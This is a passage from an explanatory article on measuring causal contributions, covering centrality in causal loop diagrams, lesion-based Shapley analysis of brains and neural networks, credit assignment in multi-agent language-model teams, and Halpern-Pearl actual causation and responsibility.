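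It also needs a lot of data, because each extra node doubles the number of possible joint states. Even for these small networks, the estimates used 100,000 simulated continuations of each sampled state.

### When the arrows are already causal

Centrality can mislead even when the network has causal arrows. Public health researchers often draw causal loop diagrams, in which a plus or minus sign on each arrow shows whether more of one factor leads to more or less of another. The diagrams represent what experts or community members believe about a problem. Many researchers use centrality to search them for leverage points, where a small change would have large effects. McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues did this for childhood obesity in *Quantifying a Systems Map* (2016) and found that known drivers were among the most central factors. This only weakly supports the method, because people may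 draw more arrows around factors they already think are important.

In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) found 29 papers that used network analysis this way, 22 of them published since 2021. To test the method's reliability, they drew five diagrams of the same system, in which people's body mass index (BMI) affects social norms about weight, and those norms affect eating and exercise. The diagrams differed only in defensible choices, such as how many intermediate steps to show.

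The rankings by betweenness changed from one diagram to another. In the original diagram, the group's norm ranked above individual BMI, which might suggest a community campaign. Adding some intermediate steps reversed the order, which might instead suggest helping individuals change their diets.

One of the changes made no mathematical difference at all. The original diagram included the gap between a person's BMI and their ideal BMI:

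gap = BMI − ideal BMI

food intake = c₁ × gap

physical activity = c₂ × gap

In this part of the diagram, the gap lies on all four routes from BMI and ideal BMI to eating and exercise, so it has the highest betweenness. Substituting the first equation into the other two removes the gap from the diagram without changing any prediction. A factor's betweenness can therefore depend on whether the person drawing the diagram named an intermediate calculation.

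Closeness was more stable when Crielaard and colleagues accounted for the arrows' directions. Among the factors that appeared in all five diagrams, the same one ranked first in four. They suspect this was a coincidence, because closeness and betweenness both leave out much of what the diagrams contain. Neither measure uses the plus and minus signs, so a factor can rank highly even if changing it would do as much harm as good. Both count only the shortest routes, although effects also travel along longer ones and around feedback loops. Both measures also treat factors as interchangeable, even when one is a national policy and another is a hormone. They score factors one at a time, whereas public health programmes usually change several things at once.

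Some of the diagrams contain overlapping factors, such as global food marketing and special offers in a local supermarket, and it is unclear what changing one without the other would mean. Researchers can also make mistakes by relying on software defaults. By default, the closeness function in NetworkX, a popular Python package, measures how easily other nodes can reach a given node, but researchers looking for leverage points usually want to know how easily that node can reach the others. If a norm affects diet and diet affects weight, the function ranks weight first and the norm last.

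The practice has continued since this critique. *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus* used network analysis to look for leverage points in a diagram of a dry region of southern Spain. Centrality may still help people decide which parts of a diagram to discuss first. But predicting the effect of an intervention requires at least a rough size and sign for each arrow, and an equation for any factor whose causes interact. For example, fewer cars on the road might increase cycling only where there are safe places to cycle.

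### Removing several parts at once

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. Damaging one region at a time gives each region's leave-one-out effect, which can be a poor guide to what happens after further damage. In the Sprague effect, first observed in cats, damage to the visual cortex impairs vision, and a second lesion, in a deeper region on the opposite side of the brain, partly restores it.

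Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which Alon Keinan, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues developed in the 2000s, uses combinations of lesions instead. The members are brain regions, neurons or connections, and v(S) is how well the system performs when every member outside S is lesioned. Researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of the members. Because they choose the lesions themselves, each marginal contribution is a causal effect.

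In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared this method with single lesions. They used an artificial network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that had evolved to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They lesioned each neuron and connection separately, then about 70,000 combinations.

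Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley score of any neuron, but removing it with all 11 of its connections did no harm. Cutting just one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

The explanation is that neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input from another neuron, numbered −4, activates it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the input as well solves the problem. A simplified game gives 1 if the network plays normally and 0 if it freezes:

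| Intact connections | Result |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| loop only | 1 |
| input only | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The loop adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins after the input, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The input adds −1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins after the loop, so its value is −1/2. The leave-one-out effects are 1 for the loop and 0 for the input, so they don't show that the input can do harm. The input also had a negative Shapley value in the real network, although cutting it alone made no particular difference.

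Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that the loop and the input had the strongest synergy of any pair of connections. In the simplified game, the loop alone contributes 0 and the input alone contributes −1, but together they contribute 0, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate contributions. The synergy comes entirely from the loop preventing harm that the input would cause. The network plays just as well with both connections removed, so their synergy is not a reason to protect them.

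Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. This is true for measuring what each part does across many states of the network. But the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed the effect of removing it from the intact network. Although neuron 0 has the highest Shapley value and about twice as many connections as the average neuron, the network can function without it.

### From small networks to language models and patients

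Removing high scorers sometimes does more harm. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the same analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 components called experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. Each layer sends each piece of text to only some of its experts. Dixit and colleagues scored the experts on arithmetic, then removed some of them and tested the model on school maths word problems. It normally solved about 65% of these.

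Removing the 70 experts with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much, and the model solved no problems without the top 40. The scores were calculated on different problems from those used in the test, so this is good evidence that they identify experts the model depends on. Low scores were a less reliable guide to the effect of removing only a few experts. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average.

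Dixit and colleagues also tested the common assumption that neurons with larger connection weights matter more, and found that it held in some networks trained to recognise handwritten digits but not in others. In a network with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was high when training penalised large weights, because the penalty shrank the weights that the network did not need.

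Researchers cannot choose patients' lesions. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) analysed 148 people examined within 12 hours of a stroke. They divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions per side. But they had only 77 patients' records for the left side and 72 for the right, so they trained a machine-learning model on these to predict a score for every combination.

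The Shapley values then depend on the model as well as the patients. If a model adds up a separate effect for each region, a region's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so the analysis cannot reveal any interaction between regions. A stroke also tends to damage several regions that share a blood supply, so the records may include no patient with damage to only one of two such regions. Age may also confound the results, since older patients may have larger strokes and also have worse symptoms for other reasons.

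### Busy members and influential ones

Researchers often build brain networks from recordings of activity, assuming that a region's activity reflects what it does. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in an artificial network of 36 units trained to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. They lesioned combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value at every time step. At each step, the values added up exactly to the network's output.

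A unit's activity was often very different from its contribution. Unit 32 contributed a lot to the output, even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007 and would have seemed almost silent in a recording. Activity and contribution rose and fell together in some units and moved in opposite directions in others.

One reason is that the network multiplies each unit's activity by a weight before adding the results to get its output. An activity of 0.005 with a weight of 100 adds as much as an activity of 0.5 with a weight of 1. Units with large weights tended to have small activity and large contributions. But the weights are only part of the explanation. Activity multiplied by weight adds up to the output, as the Shapley values do, but divides it among the units differently. Lesioning a unit changes what the other units do, and only the Shapley values account for this.

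The Shapley values also depend on how the lesions were done. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each lesion, which kept the damaged network stable. A unit's contribution is therefore what it adds after the rest of the network has had a chance to adjust, whereas a sudden injury would allow no adjustment.

Central regions can still be the most influential. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* describes virtual lesions of many combinations of regions in large-scale models of the human brain. The most influential regions were the "rich club", a set of hubs densely connected to one another. In these models, a hub sends signals along many routes at once, which extends its reach even if the individual connections are weak. In van Elteren and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, a hub's many connections kept its state stable. The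 two results are compatible because the studies used different rules for how nodes respond to one another and different kinds of intervention.

### Three macaques

Living groups can respond to a member's removal in ways that nobody has modelled. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) temporarily removed three of the four adult males from a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. These males did most of the group's policing, breaking up fights without taking sides. They intervened in only a small share of conflicts, so a count of their interventions might have made them look unimportant.

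The idea came from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. Flack (2005) notes that biologists had already used the same approach to study the effects of queens in insect colonies. The males were away for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days every two weeks. Observers recorded who groomed, played with, sat against and stayed near whom on those days and on days when nobody was missing.

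Flack and colleagues then deleted the three males from the records of normal days, which shows what the networks would look like if the other monkeys carried on as before. They compared this virtual removal with the real one, a step that most removal studies leave out. Any difference between the two had to come from changes in how the remaining monkeys behaved.

With the males actually gone, the other monkeys had fewer grooming partners (p = 0.009) and fewer play partners (p = 0.027) than the virtual removal predicted, but the number of partners they sat against did not change significantly. They spent more of their time near monkeys who were near one another, which suggests they were keeping to cliques. A leave-one-out effect calculated by deleting nodes from the recorded network would not have shown any of these changes.

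Whether centrality would have picked out these males depends on the network. Flack and colleagues chose them because other monkeys often bared their teeth at them silently, a peaceful signal that acknowledges higher status. In a network of these signals, the three males had some of the highest scores for signals received. But a monkey's betweenness in the grooming, sitting and proximity networks did not correlate significantly with the number of signals it received. The males had many partners in three of the four social networks, though they did not stand out from other well-connected monkeys. The signal network was the most informative because it reflected the males' status, which allowed them to stop fights.

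The experiment cannot show that centrality generally fails. It also cannot show how much each male mattered, because the researchers removed all three together. As a control, Flack and colleagues removed a low-ranking female, which did not disrupt the networks. But the two removals differed in the sex, rank and number of the monkeys as well as in whether they policed. A better control would have been to remove three equally well-connected monkeys who did not police. The study also covers only one group and absences of less than a day. According to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, the researchers kept the absences short because longer ones might have set off struggles for dominance. No other monkey took over the policing in that time, though one might have done so eventually. The researchers could not test the dominant female, who also polices at times, because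 removing her would have disrupted the group's entire social structure.

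## Do contribution scores for teams of AI agents depend on how agents are removed?

Removing a macaque means taking it out of the enclosure. With a team of AI agents, an experimenter can rerun the same task without any given member, but has to decide whether that member's job goes undone or, for example, a weaker model does it. The removal protocol is the rule for what, if anything, replaces a removed member, and v(S) has no definite value until somebody chooses one.

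### One reward for the whole team

Researchers first needed such scores for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A team often gets a single reward for its joint result, so a success reinforces the actions of an agent that did nothing useful as much as those of the agent that caused it. Suppose ten agents each independently gain or lose one point, and every agent receives the total as its reward. Each agent's own action then accounts for only a tenth of the variance in its reward, and the rest is noise from the other nine.

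Longer tasks make this worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that a language model working as an agent may take 10 to 100 turns or more, and that a common training method gives every step the same credit. A wrong action on the third turn then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

An older remedy is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to coalitions and tested it on the video game StarCraft II. They trained a critic, a model that predicts the team's future reward from what every agent sees and does. To value a coalition, they replaced its members' actions with the default action, left everyone else's actions unchanged, and recorded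 how far the critic's prediction fell. They then estimated Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, redrawn at every step of the game.

Nobody replays the game with those agents idle, so the credits measure effects on the critic's prediction. They measure effects on the game only if the critic's predictions are accurate in situations that may have been rare in its training, such as half the team doing nothing.

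An agent's score also depends on which action replaces its own. Suppose an agent's action gains the team 10 points, doing nothing would gain 0, and a random action would lose 4 on average. The agent's contribution is 10 compared with doing nothing and 14 compared with acting at random. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, describe an earlier study that tried three replacements for an absent agent's action: no action, a random action and a copy of a teammate's action. Using no action gave results closest to the true Shapley values. Doing nothing still differs from being absent, since an idle warehouse robot can block a corridor.

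Mahjoub and colleagues use a score that takes less computation. At each step, they copy the simulated environment, make one agent do nothing in the copy, and record how much reward the team loses on that step. The average of these losses correlated strongly with Shapley values in a simulated warehouse and a foraging game. But a robot that clears the way for a delivery ten steps later gets no credit for it, because each comparison covers only one step.

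*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) contrasts removing an agent with "retention", which keeps the other agents' answers and draws a new answer from the same agent. Retention shows which of an agent's answers to encourage, but not whether the team needs the agent. Suppose one agent's answer decides the result and is right 80% of the time. Compared with the agent's own average, a right answer gets a credit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a wrong one gets −0.8, so the agent's average credit is zero, even if the team would never succeed without it. Removing the agent would show that the team needs it.

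### SHARP hides one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a training method called SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. The same language model plays every role. After a run, SHARP hides one worker's output and checks whether the team still gets the right answer:

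credit = result of the run − result with that worker hidden

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A Shapley value averages over coalitions, but SHARP credits each worker only with its leave-one-out effect within one recorded run. If two workers both find the answer, each gets zero, because removing just one leaves the result at 1. The planner also gets zero in that run, because its credit is proportional to the average of the workers' positive credits. SHARP never tests what would happen without the planner.

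In one example, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found the figure of 92%. Without its report, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1. Another question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. With that report hidden, the planner named the Democratic-Republicans, which matched the answer key. Because the credit measures agreement with the answer key rather than historical accuracy, *Who Deserves the Reward?* classes this worker as harmful.

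Training on these credits seemed to help. SHARP adds them to the shared reward, along with a small reward for using tools correctly. It averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best method that used only a shared reward. On a test of 200 multi-step questions, SHARP scored 50.8 and the other method 47.0, a difference of about eight questions, which could be partly chance. After training, 13.0% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The other 83% had zero credit, which may mean the worker was useless or its work duplicated something the team already had.

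### Three choices behind every score

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared removal protocols directly. They built teams of language-model agents with different roles and tools, all using the model GPT-5.4, and tested them on four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft: making items in a version of the game Minecraft
- WorkBench: office tasks such as scheduling and email
- BrowseComp-Plus: research in a fixed collection of documents
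- LiveCodeBench: programming problems

Each team had four or five workers. In independent teams the workers did not communicate, and in decentralised teams they shared their findings with one another. Centralised teams also had an orchestrator, which assigned subtasks, passed on messages and wrote the final answer. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their workers also communicated directly.

A score in this study is the average effect of changing an agent:

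score(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of agents that the experimenter has already changed, so a negative score means that changing agent i makes the team worse. To calculate the score, the experimenter must choose the change (the removal protocol), the weight w(S) for each coalition, and the outcome that v measures. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case where no other agent has been changed.

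| Protocol | What takes the agent's place |
|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing |
| Simulated removal | nothing, but a model judge estimates the result without running the team |
| Model replacement | a different language model with the same role, instructions and tools |
| Prompt improvement | the same agent with better instructions |

Prompt improvement removes nobody, but it fits the same formula. The score is then the gain from giving an agent better instructions.

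### How the credit spreads

Some protocols divided credit more evenly than others. Lu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 1 if all the agents' scores are the same size and 0 if one agent has all the credit. These are the results for Shapley values in the six-member centralised PlanCraft team. The last column shows the share one agent would have, at the same entropy, if the other five divided the rest equally.

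| Protocol | Entropy | Equivalent share for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.58 | 72% |
| Simulated removal | 0.42 | 82% |
| Model replacement | 0.93 | 38% |
| Prompt improvement | 0.81 | 53% |

Deletion tends to concentrate credit on agents the team cannot run without, while replacement keeps every role filled. However, replacement gave more concentrated scores than deletion in the decentralised PlanCraft team, which had no orchestrator, and in the centralised team under leave-one-out instead of the Shapley value.

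The effects also differed in size and direction. Deleting an agent lowered success in 91% of cases, where a case is one agent in one kind of team on one benchmark. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, raised success in 46% of cases, and the typical effect was only about one percentage point. Lu and colleagues estimated the scores from 100 tasks per benchmark, so some of the small differences between agents may be noise.

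### A judge's guess instead of a rerun

Running every coalition on PlanCraft cost $264 on average for each kind of team, while asking a model judge to estimate the same results cost less than $7. Lu and colleagues checked the judge's estimates against the results of real deletions for every coalition.

On individual PlanCraft tasks, the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the smaller team failed. The table shows R² for two of the four judges. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² means that the judge did worse than guessing the average success rate for every coalition.

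| Judge | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.38 | 0.78 | −15.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.9 | −10.2 | −39.5 | −7.8 |

The stronger model was a worse judge than the weaker one. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, criticise its own estimate or take a majority vote of several estimates did not reliably help.

A judge can rank coalitions correctly and still have a very negative R². If three coalitions succeed 10%, 12% and 14% of the time and the judge predicts 50%, 52% and 54%, the order is perfect but R² is −599. Something similar happened in the centralised PlanCraft teams, where the judges' rank correlations with the real results were between 0.67 and 0.80. When the real deletions were repeated, the new results had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with the first ones, so the best judges ordered these coalitions nearly as well as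 a second experiment would. In the hybrid teams, the same judges' correlations were close to zero.

The judges did best on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked independently, with an R² of at least 0.79. Only the Coder could write the program, so it was easy to predict that any coalition without it would fail. When the agents communicated, the judges gave many coalitions without the Coder a chance of success. A judge may be adequate for screening obvious cases, but its estimates cannot replace v(S) unless someone has checked them against real runs of the same kind of team.

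*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* presents a way to score agents without removing any. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object that rerunning a team without an agent changes what later agents read and therefore what they write. Their method uses a language model to trace each part of the final answer back through one recorded run. If B finds the key evidence, C rephrases it, D writes an unused summary, and E bases the answer on B's evidence, then B and E each get half the credit. In a three-agent medical team, the method needed 86% fewer model calls than calculating Shapley values from every coalition. The two methods' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.81, which means they put about nine in ten pairs in the same order.

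The trace shows whose material the answer used, but not what the team would have done without that material. If D would have found the same evidence, deleting B might not have made the answer any worse. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage when they failed.

### Contribution or indispensability?

A team built around an orchestrator may produce nothing when the orchestrator is removed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* treats removal as defined only when the remaining system can still run. A common workaround is to assign a value of zero to any coalition that cannot run, which makes the orchestrator look very important.

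Suppose an orchestrator assigns tasks to two workers, and each worker produces 3 units of output. Each would produce 2 units if a simple script assigned the tasks instead, and nothing if it received no tasks. The orchestrator produces nothing alone.

| | Orchestrator | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value if absence means deletion | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value if a script replaces the orchestrator | 1 | 2.5 |
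| Leave-one-out effect if absence means deletion | 6 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out effect if a script replaces the orchestrator | 2 | 3 |

The full team's output stays at 6, but the orchestrator drops from first place to last. The deletion scores are right for estimating how much the team would lose if the orchestrator crashed, but deciding whether to pay for a better orchestrator requires the comparison with the script.

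The real teams showed the same contrast. In every centralised and hybrid team, the orchestrator had the most negative deletion score, between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. So these teams needed an orchestrator, but it mattered little which of the two models filled the role.

Even the orchestrator's role may be essential only to a particular design. On BrowseComp-Plus, every team whose members communicated succeeded on 42% to 49% of tasks, including the decentralised team, which had no orchestrator. The independent team, whose members did not communicate, succeeded on 4%. The workers seem to have needed communication, and an orchestrator was one way to provide it.

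The LiveCodeBench Coder was indispensable in a different sense. Deleting it lowered success by 0.62 in the independent team and 0.64 in the decentralised one, as expected when no other agent may write the program. But replacing its model also lowered success in every kind of team, so the Coder's ability mattered as well as its permissions. Comparing deletion with replacement separates these two explanations, which a deletion score alone cannot do.

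*Agent That Matters*, a closely related paper, found a similar bottleneck in MetaGPT, a team of agents assigned the roles of a software company. It describes the Product Manager as a "veto player", the game-theory term for a member without whom a coalition achieves nothing. The quality assurance agent added little or even did harm. The Product Manager could score highly because it plans well or just because the other agents wait for its output.

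Replacement scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of substitute. When Lu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, as the substitute, it produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent was much like deleting it. With other substitutes, the rankings changed mainly among the less important agents.

### When leave-one-out is enough

The choice of coalition weights often mattered less than how agents were removed. Averaged over the four kinds of team, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for deletion. For a team of five, leave-one-out requires running six versions of the team, while Shapley values require 32. Across the benchmarks, Shapley values used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

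Part of the agreement comes from indispensable agents. Both methods give such an agent the same rank, and its presence also brings their scores for the workers closer together. If nothing works without the orchestrator, a worker can add something only when it is added after the orchestrator, and by then more of the other workers are likely to be present. With five workers, the full team, which is the only case leave-one-out uses, gets a third of the weight in the cases that can contribute to a worker's Shapley value. Without an orchestrator, it would get a fifth. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation between the two methods for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

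When agents were deleted on WorkBench, the correlation was only 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Two of the five WorkBench workers had the same role and tools, so each could cover for the other, like A and B in the team of three. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while the Shapley values also counted what each agent added to smaller teams.

These disagreements had little effect on decisions. Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another in the order given by each ranking, and averaged the success rate over all the steps. This average was typically 0.38, and leave-one-out rankings did worse than Shapley rankings by 0.004. Averaging somewhat understates the difference, because it includes the original team and the team with every agent changed, which are the same for any ranking. Still, if two agents are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which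 one is ranked first.

### Matching the score to the planned change

The removal protocol had clearer practical consequences for a developer who can improve only one agent's instructions. An existing method, CG-OPO, chooses agents by their Shapley values, calculated by deleting agents. Lu and colleagues compared this with choosing agents by scores based on prompt improvement itself, testing both on tasks they had not used to calculate the scores.

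| How they chose the agent | Success after improving its prompt |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, deletion (CG-OPO) | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out, prompt improvement | 48.0% |
| Shapley value, prompt improvement | 49.1% |

These are averages over benchmarks and kinds of team. The advantage was largest on WorkBench, where the leave-one-out choice raised success by 11 points and CG-OPO's choice raised it by 4. Deletion can be a poor guide here because an essential agent may already do its job about as well as it can. Deleting the Coder, for example, was disastrous, but giving it better instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

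However, a developer needs the improved prompts before scoring them. Lu and colleagues first had an automatic method rewrite every agent's prompt, so the scores helped them choose which new prompts to use, not which to write. That is still useful, because using all of them was not always best. On PlanCraft, a team with three improved agents succeeded on 44.2% of tasks, while a fully improved team succeeded on 41.5% and used more tokens.

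### Accuracy and ethics

Changing the outcome that v measures can change the agents' ranking as much as changing the protocol does. Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time in MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses medical cases, and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on questions about medical ethics. The agents' ranking for accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking for ethics.

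Replacing the model behind the Specialist, for example, slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. The Safety Reviewer was an exception to this conflict between accuracy and ethics. Replacing its model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a change of 0.01 is one question, and a different set of questions could easily change the accuracy ranking.

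The scores nevertheless helped identify models worth replacing. Three agents seemed to hurt ethics most while adding little to accuracy, and replacing their models raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Deleting three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An agent can therefore have a harmful model but a useful role, and deleting it because of its replacement score would make the team worse.

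### Winning the work and helping the team

An agent can also contribute in several roles at once. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four agents compete for each task, using versions of the Qwen3 language model with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each agent submits a short plan, and all four grade every plan. A formula then picks a provisional winner by weighing the grades and other signs of quality against the expected cost. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner can revise their plans using a memory of past auctions, and the final winner does the task.

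When Alazraki and colleagues calculated Shapley values, an absent agent could not bid, grade plans or contribute to the memory. Without the memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value for every kind of task, although the auction did not always select it most often. Here are the agents' shares of the total for the easiest and hardest coding tasks:

| Coding tasks | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
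|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, without memory | 23% | 24% | 24% | 29% |
| Easiest, with memory | 26% | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Hardest, without memory | 0% | 10% | 25% | 66% |
| Hardest, with memory | 9% | 27% | 34% | 30% |

The smallest agent won only 5.3% of the coding tasks over the whole test with memory, far below most of its Shapley shares. Alazraki and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's help in grading plans and adding to the memory.

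For easy tasks, there is a simpler explanation. The smallest agent could solve about 87% of the easiest coding tasks by itself, and a Shapley value for four members gives a quarter of its weight to what a member achieves alone. That accounts for about 22 of the 23 percentage points in the smallest agent's share without memory. The agent gets credit for work it could do if the other three were missing, even though they usually win the auction.

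The hardest tasks fit the researchers' explanation better. The smallest agent could solve only about 4% of them alone, which would give it a share of less than 4%, but its share with memory was 9%. The rest must come from what it adds when other agents are present. The Shapley values do not show how much of this came from grading, the memory or doing tasks, because removing the agent took it out of every role at once. Removing it only from the jury, while it still bid for tasks, would measure its grading separately.

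## Can these methods say who caused a particular outcome?

The scores for teams of AI agents were averages over many tasks. When one task goes wrong, people usually want to know who caused that failure, and an average may not show this. Voting illustrates the difference well because researchers have measured both a voter's power before a vote and their responsibility for the result.

### Before and after a vote

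*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applies the Shapley value to a voting game in which v(S) is 1 if the members of S have enough votes to pass a motion, and 0 otherwise. A member's Shapley value in this game, called the Shapley–Shubik index, is the chance that the member casts the deciding vote if members vote yes one after another in a random order. With 11 voters and a simple majority, each voter's index is 1/11.

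The index was meant to help people design legislatures, because voting rules can hide a bias that nobody intended. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest shareholder can pass a motion with either of the others, but those two cannot pass one together. The indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the shareholder with one.

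Because the index depends only on the rules, it stays the same however people vote. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a degree of responsibility that depends on what happened:

responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on this person. After a 6–5 vote, any yes-voter could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each yes-voter has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have had to switch first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. People who voted no have a responsibility of 0 for the motion passing.

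| Vote | Shapley–Shubik index | Yes-voter's responsibility | Yes-voter's equal share of the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 8–3 | 1/11 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 6–5 | 1/11 | 1 | 1/6 |

The last column gives the Shapley value in a game played only by the people who voted yes, where a member counted as absent votes no. These shares always add up to 1. The responsibilities can't serve as shares, because they add up to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote. Each responsibility shows how close the result came to depending on that person. An engineer can also use responsibilities to find a component whose failure alone would change the outcome, since its responsibility is 1.

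### Two sufficient causes

Assigning someone a degree of responsibility first requires testing whether they were a cause at all. Chockler and Halpern used Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) explains this definition with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either could have started the fire alone. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Neither the lightning nor the match passes this but-for test, because the other would have started the fire anyway.

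Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the lightning is a cause of the fire if the fire would have depended on it had something else been different. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause of the fire, and each voter in the 11–0 vote is a cause of the result.

If the wood were so wet that the fire needed both, each would again be a cause. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but each cause's degree of responsibility is 1/2 when either cause is enough and 1 when the fire needs both.

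### A backup that would have acted

The definition has to limit which hypothetical changes are allowed, or too many things would count as causes. In a standard example of what philosophers call pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, though most people would say that her throw, and not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

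A model that records only who threw can't distinguish them. Halpern therefore adds variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit

bottle shatters = either rock hits

To test whether Billy's throw was a cause, suppose Suzy had not thrown. The bottle would then have depended on Billy's throw. But the definition also requires the throw to remain sufficient when we restore what actually happened between the throw and the outcome. Billy's rock did not hit, and restoring that fact means the bottle does not break, so his throw fails the test. Suzy's throw passes because restoring the fact that her rock hit leaves the bottle broken.

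Suzy's responsibility is less clear. Chockler and Halpern calculate 1/2 in the model that records only throws, because Billy's throw would have to change before hers could make a difference. In the fuller model they get 1, because we can change only Suzy's throw and still assume that Billy's rock missed. But this requires imagining that Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 again.

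The definition itself also has several versions. In the 2015 version, which *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) sets out, we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw is still a cause, but the cause of the forest fire is now the lightning and the match together, and the cause of the 11–0 vote's outcome is any six voters together. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proves that any part of a cause in this version is a cause in both earlier ones. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. It develops twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to the 2015 version.

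### Two days with the same value function

The team of three had a case of pre-emption on Tuesday, when C finished A's draft and left B's unused. Suppose all three came in again on Wednesday, but C finished B's draft instead.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that C finished | A's | B's |
| Result | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values of A, B and C | 5/3, 5/3, 8/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 8/3 |
| Leave-one-out effects of A, B and C | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
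| Actual causes of the 6 | A and C | B and C |

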